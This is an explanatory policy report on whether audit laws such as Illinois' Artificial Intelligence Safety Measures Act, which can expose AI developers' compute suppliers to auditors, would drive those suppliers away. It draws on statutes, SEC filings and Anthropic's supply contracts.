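# Does making AI developers name their suppliers to auditors drive the suppliers away?

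## AI developers' suppliers and the argument that disclosure drives them away

Companies that develop large AI models need a lot of computing power to train them and run them for customers. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta can pay for their own chips and data centres, but younger developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent or buy most of their computing power from other companies. Some laws, including the Illinois audit law, now require developers of the most capable models to open their records to an independent auditor, who checks whether they follow the law or their own safety rules.

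Those records can reveal who the suppliers are. One objection to such audits is that suppliers who value their privacy will stop dealing with any developer that has to name them. As of December 2026, there is no documented case of a supplier leaving an AI developer because an auditor learned its name. The objection therefore rests on reasoning about what suppliers would do and on similar cases in which someone named a company's suppliers or customers to auditors, regulators, investors or the public.

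### Who the suppliers are

Nvidia and AMD design the specialised chips that do the calculations, and contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC make them. Google and Amazon have their own chips, the TPU and Trainium. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, according to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*.

Cloud providers rent out computing power from data centres they own or lease. The largest are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Dagens PS's *Neocloud-jättarna är tungt belånade*, a Swedish summary of reporting by The Economist, some 200 smaller firms known as neoclouds compete with them by buying advanced chips and renting them out, and many began as cryptocurrency miners.

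A hosting provider owns or runs the building, power and cooling for another company's chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* reports that Hut 8 and TeraWulf, both former cryptocurrency miners, are building data centres for Anthropic to use.

A single purchase of compute can involve all of these. Financial Express' *Anthropic's $35 billion Lambda Deal*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, traced one chain in Nueces County, Texas. Hut 8 is building the data centre and will operate it. Nvidia holds the lease. Lambda, a neocloud in which Nvidia has invested, bought the chips from Nvidia and sells the compute to Anthropic. If an auditor asked Anthropic who supplies the compute, it could correctly answer "Lambda" without naming Hut 8 or Nvidia.

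### Why an auditor would want the names

A trained model's weights are a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's safeguards. To judge whether the weights are secure, an auditor has to know which buildings hold copies and who can get into them. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign, commits them to keeping an internal registry of all devices and locations that store unreleased weights, restricting access to data centres and inspecting them regularly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, goes further and calls for an inventory of all suppliers by identity, product and level of risk, and for contracts that pass security duties down to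 subcontractors.

In November 2025, Habryka argued in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that data-centre executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft could reach the machines that run Claude, and that Anthropic's safety policy had promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's side replied that the policy put sophisticated insiders out of scope. Habryka objected that "insiders" would then cover some 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have guessed 50 to 100. Anthropic's side also doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Jason Clinton, a security officer at Anthropic, wrote that all cloud environments get the same protections but that he could not discuss specific partnerships. An auditor with the list of sites might be able to settle this disagreement, but readers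 of a web forum cannot.

Names also help with measuring compute, which matters legally because several US state laws define a frontier developer by training compute above 10^26 operations. A cloud provider can work out each customer's use from records that it already keeps for billing, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, pointed out in a paper on the roles such firms could play in oversight. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the sum:

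compute = peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% of peak for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds). That is roughly 10^25 operations, a tenth of the legal threshold. If the developer rented one such block from each of ten providers, it could reach the threshold while each provider saw only a tenth of the total. *Near-Term Verification Methods* raises the same problem for export controls and proposes that cloud providers share information. Alternatively, an auditor who has all ten names can add up the operations across providers.

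The list of sites may also be incomplete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a check called compute accounting, which adds up the operator's declared and verified uses, compares the total with what the chips could have done in that time, and tests whether enough capacity is left over for a hidden training run. The totals never match exactly. For example, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. A missing site is a worse problem because, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the check rules out undeclared use only among the clusters being counted. If a data centre is omitted, both its capacity and its use are left out of the comparison, so the check doesn't reveal the omission.

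Not every audit needs suppliers' names. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks or months testing one system and relies heavily on the company's own statements, so the auditor has little need for a supplier's name. The next level adds records of how the company allocates its compute, and only the two highest levels would be likely to catch an undisclosed major training run. The paper also lists questioning outside parties as a possible source of audit evidence, and an auditor cannot question a supplier without knowing who it is.

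### Four audiences and four responses

It matters a good deal whether a supplier's name reaches an auditor, a regulator, investors or the general public. Auditors can work under strict secrecy. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement, and the EU code requires outside evaluators who need confidential commercial information to agree to protect it. A regulator can keep secrets too, but it has powers over the supplier that an auditor lacks and may share what it knows with other agencies. Among investors, a lender can read a contract in private, but a stock-market filing is public. Publishing the name also reveals it to competitors, campaigners and hackers.

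Companies already take some care over what they disclose. In July 2026 Hut 8 (2026) told its investors about a second 15-year, $9.8 billion lease at the Nueces County site and described the tenant only as a "high-investment-grade company". EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* reported that on December 1 Hut 8 announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with a frontier AI developer, which it also did not name. In both cases the supplier named itself and withheld the customer's name, so the announcements show that secrecy is normal in the business but not that data center hosts are the ones who want it.

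A supplier that dislikes being named can end the contract, decline to renew it, charge more, or stay and withhold information. Only ending a contract and declining to renew or sign one count as withdrawal. If the supplier charges more, the developer still keeps the compute. The developer also keeps it if the supplier withholds information, but withholding damages the audit and would not show up in a count of departures. Suppliers are currently well placed to charge more. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reported in October 2026 that established suppliers were demanding multi-year contracts with larger down payments, and that the rent for Nvidia's H100 chips had risen 60% in a year.

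### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the objection runs:

1. The auditor learns the supplier's name.
2. The name may travel further, to a regulator, investors or the public.
3. Being known as the developer's supplier is costly.
4. That cost exceeds the value of the contract.
5. The supplier leaves.

All five have to hold, and they need different evidence. Whether auditors learn a supplier's name depends on what the law lets them see, so for Illinois the relevant evidence is the text of its audit law.

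Whether a supplier's name spreads beyond the auditor depends on confidentiality rules and on how people handle documents. Some of that spread is intended. Brundage and colleagues would publish redacted reports but send full ones to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators. Anthropic's stock-market filings and Europe's public lists of cloud suppliers are useful examples because they made suppliers' names public. The objection, though, depends on how much an audit adds to the chance of exposure. Hut 8 withheld its tenant's name in Nueces County, but within months The Wall Street Journal had reported that the leaseholder was Nvidia, with no auditor involved.

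Suppliers whose names become known might be harmed by protesters, by hackers trying to reach the model weights, or by a government hostile to the developer. Habryka, while pressing Anthropic for more detail, conceded that verifiable information about security can also help attackers. Three groups of cases offer evidence of how large these harms get: data-centre projects whose backers became known to local communities, drug companies identified as suppliers for executions in the United States, and the Pentagon's order that suppliers stop dealing with Anthropic.

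Those cases, and the US government's demands that chip makers and cloud firms name their customers, also bear on whether disclosure harms a supplier more than the contract benefits it, and whether the supplier then leaves. An unhappy supplier may be bound until its contract expires, or may agree to stay for a higher price. Complaints are therefore weaker evidence than exits that disclosure drives suppliers away.

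### When a supplier would leave

The last three steps can be put as a rule. A supplier leaves when

pL + C > M + X

where p is the chance that the name escapes, L the supplier's loss if it does, C the cost of being audited, M the remaining profit on the contract and X the cost of leaving, such as damages for breach. The left side is what staying is expected to cost because of the audit, and the right side is what leaving would cost.

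The numbers below are invented, and X is zero throughout, which favours the objection.

| Supplier | M | L | p | C | pL + C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud firm | $2 billion | $200 million | 0.05 | $10 million | $20 million | stays |
| Small host | $1 million | $30 million | 0.05 | $0.1 million | $1.6 million | leaves |
| Small host, better confidentiality | $1 million | $30 million | 0.01 | $0.1 million | $0.4 million | stays |

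The large firm faces an expected cost of $20 million against $2 billion of profit. Even if its name were certain to leak, the cost would be only $210 million, so no confidentiality rule affects its decision. The small host's expected cost of $1.6 million exceeds its $1 million of profit, so it would leave. It would stay if better confidentiality brought the probability of a leak below p = (M + X − C) / L, which here is 0.9 / 30, or 3%.

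The small host is $0.6 million short, so a developer can also keep it by paying it an extra amount slightly above that. The developer should be willing to do so whenever finding a replacement would cost more. Even where the rule predicts an exit, then, the outcome may be a higher price.

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a whole audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest level, $1 million or more at the next, and several million dollars a year at the top two. A supplier would do only part of that work, so a C of $0.1 million is plausible for a small host, and a C of $10 million for a cloud firm looks high, which favors the objection.

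M is often far larger than $1 million. Hut 8 expects its second Nueces County lease, for 352 megawatts, to bring in an average of $655 million a year in net operating income, which leaves out interest and some other costs. Anthropic has become open to data centres as small as 50 megawatts, according to The Indian Express, and at Hut 8's rate one of those would earn roughly $90 million a year. Some hosts do have only $1 million at stake. Hindustan Times described AI servers in what appeared to be a converted chicken coop in rural America, but it said such small clusters were useful mainly to startups working on smaller models, few of which would come near 10^26 operations. Anthropic has also considered deals for tiny amounts of compute, though, so small hosts may not serve only startups.

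M is what the contract brings in beyond the costs the supplier would save by leaving, which don't include chips already bought or loans already taken. None of the five largest listed neoclouds makes an operating profit, and together they carry about $61 billion in loans, Dagens PS reported. If M meant accounting profit, it would be negative for these companies, and under the rule they would already be leaving.

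X is rarely zero either. Nscale, another neocloud, can use its Anthropic contract as collateral to finance a data centre it has yet to build, according to Financial Express, so it could lose the data centre if it walked away. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth around $190 billion in mid-2026, so leaving would hurt its own investment. The contract terms are only a limited guide to X. Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) reported that roughly 80% of Anthropic's contractual obligations are non-cancellable or require payment regardless of use. Those terms raise M by making the supplier's income more certain, but they bind Anthropic and leave open what the supplier would owe if it broke the contract. Anthropic can largely cancel its deal with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX has much less guaranteed income.

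The shortage of compute, however, supports the objection. If a host can quickly re-let its space at the same price, it gives up almost no profit by dropping one customer, so even a modest pL + C could be enough to make it do so. This argument is weaker where only other frontier developers could take the space, because an audit law that covers the old tenant will probably cover the new one.

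## The Illinois audit law and what its auditors may see

The objection that suppliers will withdraw assumes that auditors learn their names, and in Illinois that depends on the wording of one statute. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 7, 2026. It is the first US law to require large AI developers to hire outside auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' client note *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit duty begins in 2028, so no auditor has used the law's access right yet and no court has interpreted it.

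### Who is covered and who may audit

The Act defines a frontier developer by the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, and it counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The audit duty falls only on a "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, and recurs every year.

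A company that only rents out chips or buildings doesn't train models, so the Act places no duty on it. The auditor has no right to enter a supplier's premises or demand its records, and can learn about a host in Texas only through the developer. In the rule for when a supplier would leave, this keeps C, the supplier's cost of being audited, close to zero unless the supplier's contract obliges it to help with the audit. But some suppliers do train large models. Google supplies Anthropic with chips and builds its own models, so it would probably face an audit as a developer.

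The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack safety expertise and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience.

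A small pool of auditors is a drawback for suppliers, because if two or three firms audit every large developer, each could see supply contracts from much of the market. The independence rule also doesn't cover ties between auditors and suppliers, so a firm that advises one cloud provider could audit a developer that buys from a rival provider. The only check is that the audit report must describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, including those of its staff.

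### Whether the access right reaches suppliers' names

The Act does not require developers to fill in a list of suppliers. The closest requirement is a yearly disclosure statement to the state, due from January 2027, which covers the developer's names, addresses, contacts and owners. A privately held developer has to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. A cloud provider that had invested in its customer could therefore appear in the statement, but as an owner. Publicly traded developers list only holders of 50% or more.

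The auditor has a much broader right, to see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. Whether that includes a supplier's name depends on what the auditor has to check. The statute limits the audit to compliance with Section 10, which leaves out the ownership statement and the rules on reporting incidents. Latham & Watkins, however, describe the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act.

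Section 10 centers on the frontier AI framework, a document that the developer must publish and follow. It describes how the developer manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer secures unreleased model weights against modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The dispute between Habryka and Anthropic's side was largely about whether people at cloud companies counted as insiders. Under the Act, the framework must address these people whether or not they are insiders, though it might do so by stating that some threats are out of scope.

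How much an auditor needs suppliers' names depends on what the developer has promised in its framework. Suppose the developer promises that only people it has vetted can enter rooms where weights are stored. To check this, an auditor would want a list of the rooms, the entry logs for a sample of them, and the contract terms binding whoever runs the building. Suppliers' names would normally appear in all of these, although the developer could replace them with codes for part of the work. If the developer promises only to encrypt stored weights and limit which employees can decrypt them, the auditor could test most of that from the developer's own systems and might never need to know who owns the buildings.

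The developer writes the framework, so it has a good deal of control over whether suppliers' names are necessary for the audit. The Act requires it to describe its approach to securing weights but sets no minimum standard. A developer whose host does not want to be named could leave the framework vague about physical security, which would keep the host but make the audit less useful.

Vagueness might not keep suppliers out of the audit, because other parts of Section 10 could also bring them in. The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls, including the senior staff responsible for how its employees and "contractors" carry out the framework. The Act doesn't define contractors, but a cloud provider that stores weights under contract is plausibly one.

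Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how the developer follows its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If an executive claims that all cloud environments get the same protections, as Jason Clinton of Anthropic did on LessWrong, an auditor may want to compare those environments, and that would be hard without knowing which ones they are. Checking that the developer has published a report on every new frontier model could also involve compute records, though the total compute for each model would be enough.

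The access right probably covers the names of companies whose machines hold the weights. These include most cloud providers a developer uses, since a computer needs a copy of at least some of a model's weights to train or run it. It is less clear whether the right covers hosting providers, because they matter mainly if the auditor is checking who can enter the building. It probably doesn't cover chip manufacturers or power companies. In the Nueces County chain, an auditor would most likely see Lambda's name and would have a reason to ask about Hut 8 if physical access were at issue. Nvidia's role as leaseholder would seldom matter.

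A developer could also refuse to name a supplier, and the Act doesn't provide for anyone to settle a dispute over what is reasonably necessary. The Illinois Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to have the required audit done, but the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. That is small beside the income at stake in a lease like Hut 8's in Nueces County, so a developer that expected to lose a host of that size might prefer to pay the penalty. It would have difficulty doing so quietly, though, because the right of access is part of Section 10, and the auditor would have to describe any material breach in a report that the developer must then publish.

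### Whose secrets the Act protects

Developers can impose security protocols on the auditor. These may restrict note-taking and the copying, keeping or removal of materials, and may require confidentiality and on-premise review. The auditor may therefore have to read contracts and site lists at a place the developer chooses and leave without a copy. Outside the developer, a supplier's name would then remain only in the report, in any notes the developer allowed, and in the memories of the people who read it. The protocols can limit how the auditor handles material, but the developer cannot use them as a ground for withholding it.

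The protocols' stated purpose is to protect the developer's trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security and public safety. The Illinois General Assembly did not include suppliers' secrets. The omission matters less in practice because the developer's own confidential information includes who its suppliers are and what it pays them.

The larger problem for suppliers is that the protection is optional and the developer controls it. The Act gives a supplier no right to be told that an auditor has seen its name, or to require on-premise review. It also sets no penalty for an auditor who leaks. The developer could sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, but the supplier might not be a party to it. A supplier that wants these protections has to negotiate them in its own contract, and it has time to do so. Latham & Watkins advise developers to write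 the protocols into their agreements with auditors well before 2028.

The rules on redaction are narrower. When a developer publishes a document, it may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. This list omits confidential business information, which the security protocols cover. A supplier's name can easily be confidential without being a trade secret, because a trade secret must have commercial value that comes from being secret. Nvidia's lease in Nueces County could hardly be a trade secret once the press had reported it.

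Cybersecurity is the strongest of the other grounds for redaction, at least for data centres, because publishing which buildings hold the weights would help thieves find them. If the model could help someone make a weapon, public safety and national security would justify the same redaction. These grounds help little if the supplier worries about what its other customers or its neighbours will think. A developer could argue that protests at a data centre endanger public safety, but that would be a stretch for a supplier that only leases chips.

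Compliance with other laws is the ground for redaction most likely to cover a supplier's own secrets. A developer may redact something a supplier told it in confidence if trade-secret law forbids revealing it. A confidentiality clause in a supply contract may not be enough, since a contract is not itself a federal or state law.

### Where the audit report goes

An audit report under the Act doesn't have to name any supplier. It has to cover, among other things, whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, the methods of the audit and "the nature of the information reviewed". An auditor could meet the last requirement by writing that it had read the developer's hosting contracts. A supplier is most likely to be named when the auditor finds a failure at a particular site, which is also when the supplier would most want to stay unnamed.

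Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. As far as security allows, the developer must describe what kind of information each redaction removes and why. A reader might therefore learn that the developer had removed a hosting provider's name for cybersecurity reasons, without learning the name. The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

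The Act also exempts some documents from the Illinois Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request state records. The exemption covers unredacted audit reports held by either office and any auditor's notes and working papers that reach them. Since officials normally receive redacted copies, it would matter mostly if the Attorney General sued a developer and obtained the full file. On its own, it probably wouldn't stop a court from ordering disclosure in a lawsuit. It does not cover the ownership statements, though the state's general exemptions might protect parts of them.

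A security incident could reveal a supplier's name to officials without an audit. If someone stole model weights from a host's building and a death or injury resulted, the developer would have 72 hours to report it. Officials may pass such reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. They must first strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, not only the developer's. The report needs only a date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies, so it might not name the host.

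All this gives a developer good ways to limit p, the chance that a supplier's name leaks. In the invented example, the small host would stay only if p was below 3%. On-premise review and a ban on notes might well keep p that low, but the Act doesn't guarantee that the developer will use them.

### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. Trahan has since revised it, and it had not become law by early December. The July version has two tiers of audit, one for large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and one for very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. The audit and registration sections don't mention compute suppliers, but the bill would share what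 auditors learn more widely than the Illinois law does.

| | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with Section 10 | Compliance with the developer's framework | Whether the framework and practices are adequate |
| What the auditor can see | Materials | Materials, records, staff, systems and other information | The same, unredacted |
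| Trade secrets the developer can redact | Its own | Its own | Trade secrets in general |
| What officials receive | Redacted report | Redacted report, plus an unredacted copy of anything redacted | Full report, and supporting materials on request |
| Specific public-records exemption | Yes | No | Yes |

The last two rows matter most to suppliers. For a very large developer, the Commerce Department could ask for the materials behind an assessment, which might include hosting contracts. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the full assessment reports. For a merely large developer, the Commerce Department would receive unredacted copies, which would have no specific exemption from public-records requests, although the general federal exemption for confidential commercial information would probably apply. The top tier's treatment of trade secrets is better for suppliers, because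 a developer could redact a supplier's secret without having to show that the secret was also its own.

Very large developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization, or IVO. Each IVO would have to keep the materials supporting its reports for at least five years, whereas a developer under the Illinois Act can forbid its auditor to keep anything. An IVO could pass part of the work to subcontractors under the same confidentiality duties. Developers could impose security rules on an IVO too, but only narrow ones, and the IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on what it could see.

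A vague framework would also offer less protection, since the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements and the IVO would judge whether the safeguards were good enough. The IVO would find it hard to leave out physical security at a host's site. Under the July text, any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights is also a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt, so officials would hear about break-ins at suppliers more often.

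One clause could bind suppliers directly. The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind anyone who knows of it and takes part with the developer in the suspended work, which would seem to include a cloud provider that knowingly kept a forbidden training run going. To use the clause against a cloud provider, officials would have to know who the provider was.

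The Illinois agency can designate a federal law with equivalent audits and incident reporting, and a developer may then comply with that law instead of the Illinois one. If Congress passed something like the July bill and Illinois designated it, a supplier's exposure would depend on the federal rules.

### California's auditor laws and the White House accord

California regulates auditors, but its law states that no developer has to use one. Under *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, a state agency designates qualified IVOs, using criteria due by January 1, 2028. An IVO may redact "trade secrets" from its yearly report on its methods, and the law doesn't limit whose secrets these can be. The law doesn't mention suppliers, and a supplier's name would have little reason to appear in the report, which covers the IVO's standards and not a particular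 client.

Its companion sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date bans unregistered auditors from doing audits that assess compliance with state law. According to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), earlier versions would have barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The summary of the final version doesn't list that rule or mention suppliers. Because the rule would have bound auditors directly, it would have protected suppliers whatever the developer had negotiated. The Illinois Act has no such rule.

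The White House accord is voluntary. President Trump and six companies signed it on September 29, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business agreed to several layers of checks on their models, including an independent auditor. Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the companies have now set a December 31 deadline for hiring an auditor, but no deadline for the auditors to finish.

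The auditor is to assess whether the company's controls and monitoring work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document sets no common auditor or testing method. The controls the document describes concern what models do, such as hacking into systems or helping with biological threats. None of them cover suppliers, though an auditor and a company could agree to look at suppliers too.

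The list of signatories is more informative. Nvidia sells chips, Google and SpaceX supply compute to Anthropic, and all three have agreed to let outside auditors in, which is some evidence that large suppliers find audits tolerable. But each signed as a company that builds models, and their business with AI developers was already well known, so their signing is little evidence of how a small, unknown host would react.

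### What supporters and critics have argued

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that gave input on the wording of the Illinois bill, compares AI auditors in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* to the accounting firms that check large companies' books and stake their reputations on the result. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. Concern for their reputations might also discourage auditors from leaking suppliers' names, although Andersen's offence was approving bad accounts rather than revealing a client's secrets.

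Critics have mostly written about the burdens on developers. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports under the Illinois Act could become roadmaps for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. The Business Software Alliance raised concerns about the cost of audits and the immaturity of the field in a letter about AB 1405, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed that bill as premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal.

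The complaint closest to the withdrawal objection concerns a federal proposal with licensed IVOs. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, as saying the proposal's auditing and data-sharing rules "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". Private records could include supply contracts, so his concern would cover the first two steps of the objection, in which an auditor learns a supplier's name and the name then spreads. Neither he nor the other critics claim that suppliers would be harmed as a result or leave.

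Cooley's warning could extend to suppliers more easily than Hedger's. If a report recorded a security failure at a host's building, someone suing the developer might use the report, and the developer might then try to recover its losses from the host. For a host with poor security, this could be worse than being named. But the risk would come from the audit finding the failure, and an audit that never found such failures would not be worth much.

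On December 1, 2026, almost five months after Pritzker signed the Act, Hut 8 announced its 18-year lease with an unnamed frontier AI developer. Most of that lease will run after the Illinois audits begin. This is one recent sign that the prospect of an audit does not always stop a host from signing, though Hut 8 may not have considered the Act, and it may have negotiated strict confidentiality terms.

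## Stock-market filings that named Anthropic's compute suppliers

An Illinois auditor would learn a supplier's name in private, usually under confidentiality terms. A stock-market filing makes the name public, often with the price, so filings are a harsher test of whether suppliers mind disclosure. SpaceX and Anthropic both prepared to go public in 2026, and each had to tell investors about the compute Anthropic buys from SpaceX.

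### What companies must file and what they may redact

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. The form covers the company's business, finances and risks, and the company attaches its material contracts, roughly those that would matter to a reasonable investor. Ordinary purchase contracts are exempt unless the business substantially depends on them. The SEC gives the example of a contract to buy most of the goods or services a company needs. A frontier developer's largest compute contracts could well meet this test, but a million-dollar lease with a small host would not.

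The company may redact parts of a contract before filing it. Since 2019 it has not needed the SEC's permission, as long as the redacted terms are not material and the company treats that kind of information as private or confidential. It has to mark each gap, and SEC staff can ask for the full text. The Illinois Act lets a developer redact a trade secret however much it would interest readers, but the SEC's rule requires a company to disclose material terms even if they are confidential. The more a company depends on a supplier, the harder it is to withhold that supplier's name. As in Illinois, a supplier that wants its customer to redact something has to negotiate for it.

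Private companies avoid nearly all of this. *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) argued that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed less about their finances and operations than listed companies because the JOBS Act of 2012 let them raise large sums without public filings. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) called for reversing those changes. Anthropic has since given up the exemption by going public. OpenAI has filed only confidentially and will not list its shares this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic's contracts are therefore the better test for now.

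### SpaceX's filing in May

SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, made its S-1 filing public on May 20. The software developer Willison (2026) copied the passage about Anthropic onto his blog. The passage describes contracts for computing capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, SpaceX's data centres in Tennessee and Mississippi. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee while capacity built up in May and June 2026, and either side could end the contracts on 90 days' notice. Thirty-five months at the full rate come to $43.75 billion, and the two months at a lower fee account for the rest of the total in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

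Investors already knew the supplier's name before SpaceX's filing. Anthropic had announced on May 6 that it would use all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). The filing added the price and the exit terms two weeks later. It therefore tests whether publishing a contract's terms drives a supplier away, but is only a weak test of whether naming the supplier does.

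SpaceX also had reasons to want the publicity. It was trying to raise $75 billion from investors, and it had lost $4.3 billion on revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* (2026). At the full rate, Anthropic alone would add $3.75 billion in revenue a quarter. SpaceX told investors that it expected to sign more contracts like this one, and having a large named customer would help. Being known as Anthropic's supplier was good for business, so SpaceX's loss from being named (L in the rule for when a supplier leaves) was probably negative.

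### Anthropic's filing in October

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its own S-1. From then on, any large supplier that signed with Anthropic could expect investors to read about the contract. Anthropic published the S-1 on October 26.

The filing put the SpaceX agreements, signed between May and October, at up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Tesla Mag's *120,5 milliards de dollars* (2026), a French account based on it. Payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The two figures are roughly consistent, since 36 months at $3.1 billion, from January 2027 to December 2029, come to $111.6 billion, leaving about $9 billion for the build-up in 2026.

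The monthly payment is about two and a half times the one SpaceX disclosed in May, so the business between the two companies grew after SpaceX published its terms. Higher prices could explain only part of the increase. Even if SpaceX had raised its prices by 60% in five months, as much as H100 rents rose in a year, Anthropic would still be buying about 50% more capacity than under the May terms.

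The $120.5 billion is a maximum, and much less of it is certain. Neither side can cancel before January or March 2027, depending on the agreement, and after that either may leave on 90 days' notice. If one side gave notice on both agreements at the first opportunity, payments would end around June 2027 and total less than $28 billion. In its May filing, SpaceX mentioned the 90-day right but no minimum term. Either the later agreements added one, or SpaceX left it out of its summary.

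The same filing named Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD as suppliers. Anthropic committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, or about $11 billion a year. SpaceX would receive about $37 billion a year at its full rate, but that is a maximum, whereas Amazon's figure is a minimum. Some of these relationships were already public, though not all of their terms were. When Anthropic announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for Google's TPU chips in April, it gave no dollar figure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

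SpaceX was less open in its third-quarter report, where it attributed 34.5% of its revenue to an unnamed "Customer B". US accounting standards require a company to report when a single customer provides a tenth or more of its revenue, but they don't require it to name the customer. On October 29 Bloomberg reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Customer B was Anthropic. Anthropic's filing had named SpaceX as a supplier three days earlier. A customer's filing can therefore identify a supplier even if the supplier doesn't name the customer in its own reports.

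### Why the press totals differ

Press reports have put Anthropic's total compute commitments between $518 billion and about $900 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares the Reuters and MarketWatch estimates and says they are not interchangeable. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) repeats a range from Fortune, and Tom's Hardware calculated its own total.

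| Total | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, September 29 | Expected spending over a decade, from an earlier confidential draft |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune | $417 billion in agreements that begin in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| About $800 billion | Tom's Hardware | Its own sum of contracts for TPU and GPU capacity |
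| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch, October 26 | Potential spending, with firm commitments and ceilings added together |
| About $900.9 billion | Anthropic's amended filing, November 10 | All commitments, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure |

Some of the gap comes from timing. Around September 30, a day after Reuters published its figure, Anthropic began signing leases and purchase commitments for a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and pays other companies to house them. Its lease payments come to $125.2 billion before interest, and the Reuters total may well leave them out. The rest of the gap comes mostly from what each outlet counted, since an amount Anthropic must pay regardless is very different from a maximum like the SpaceX figure.

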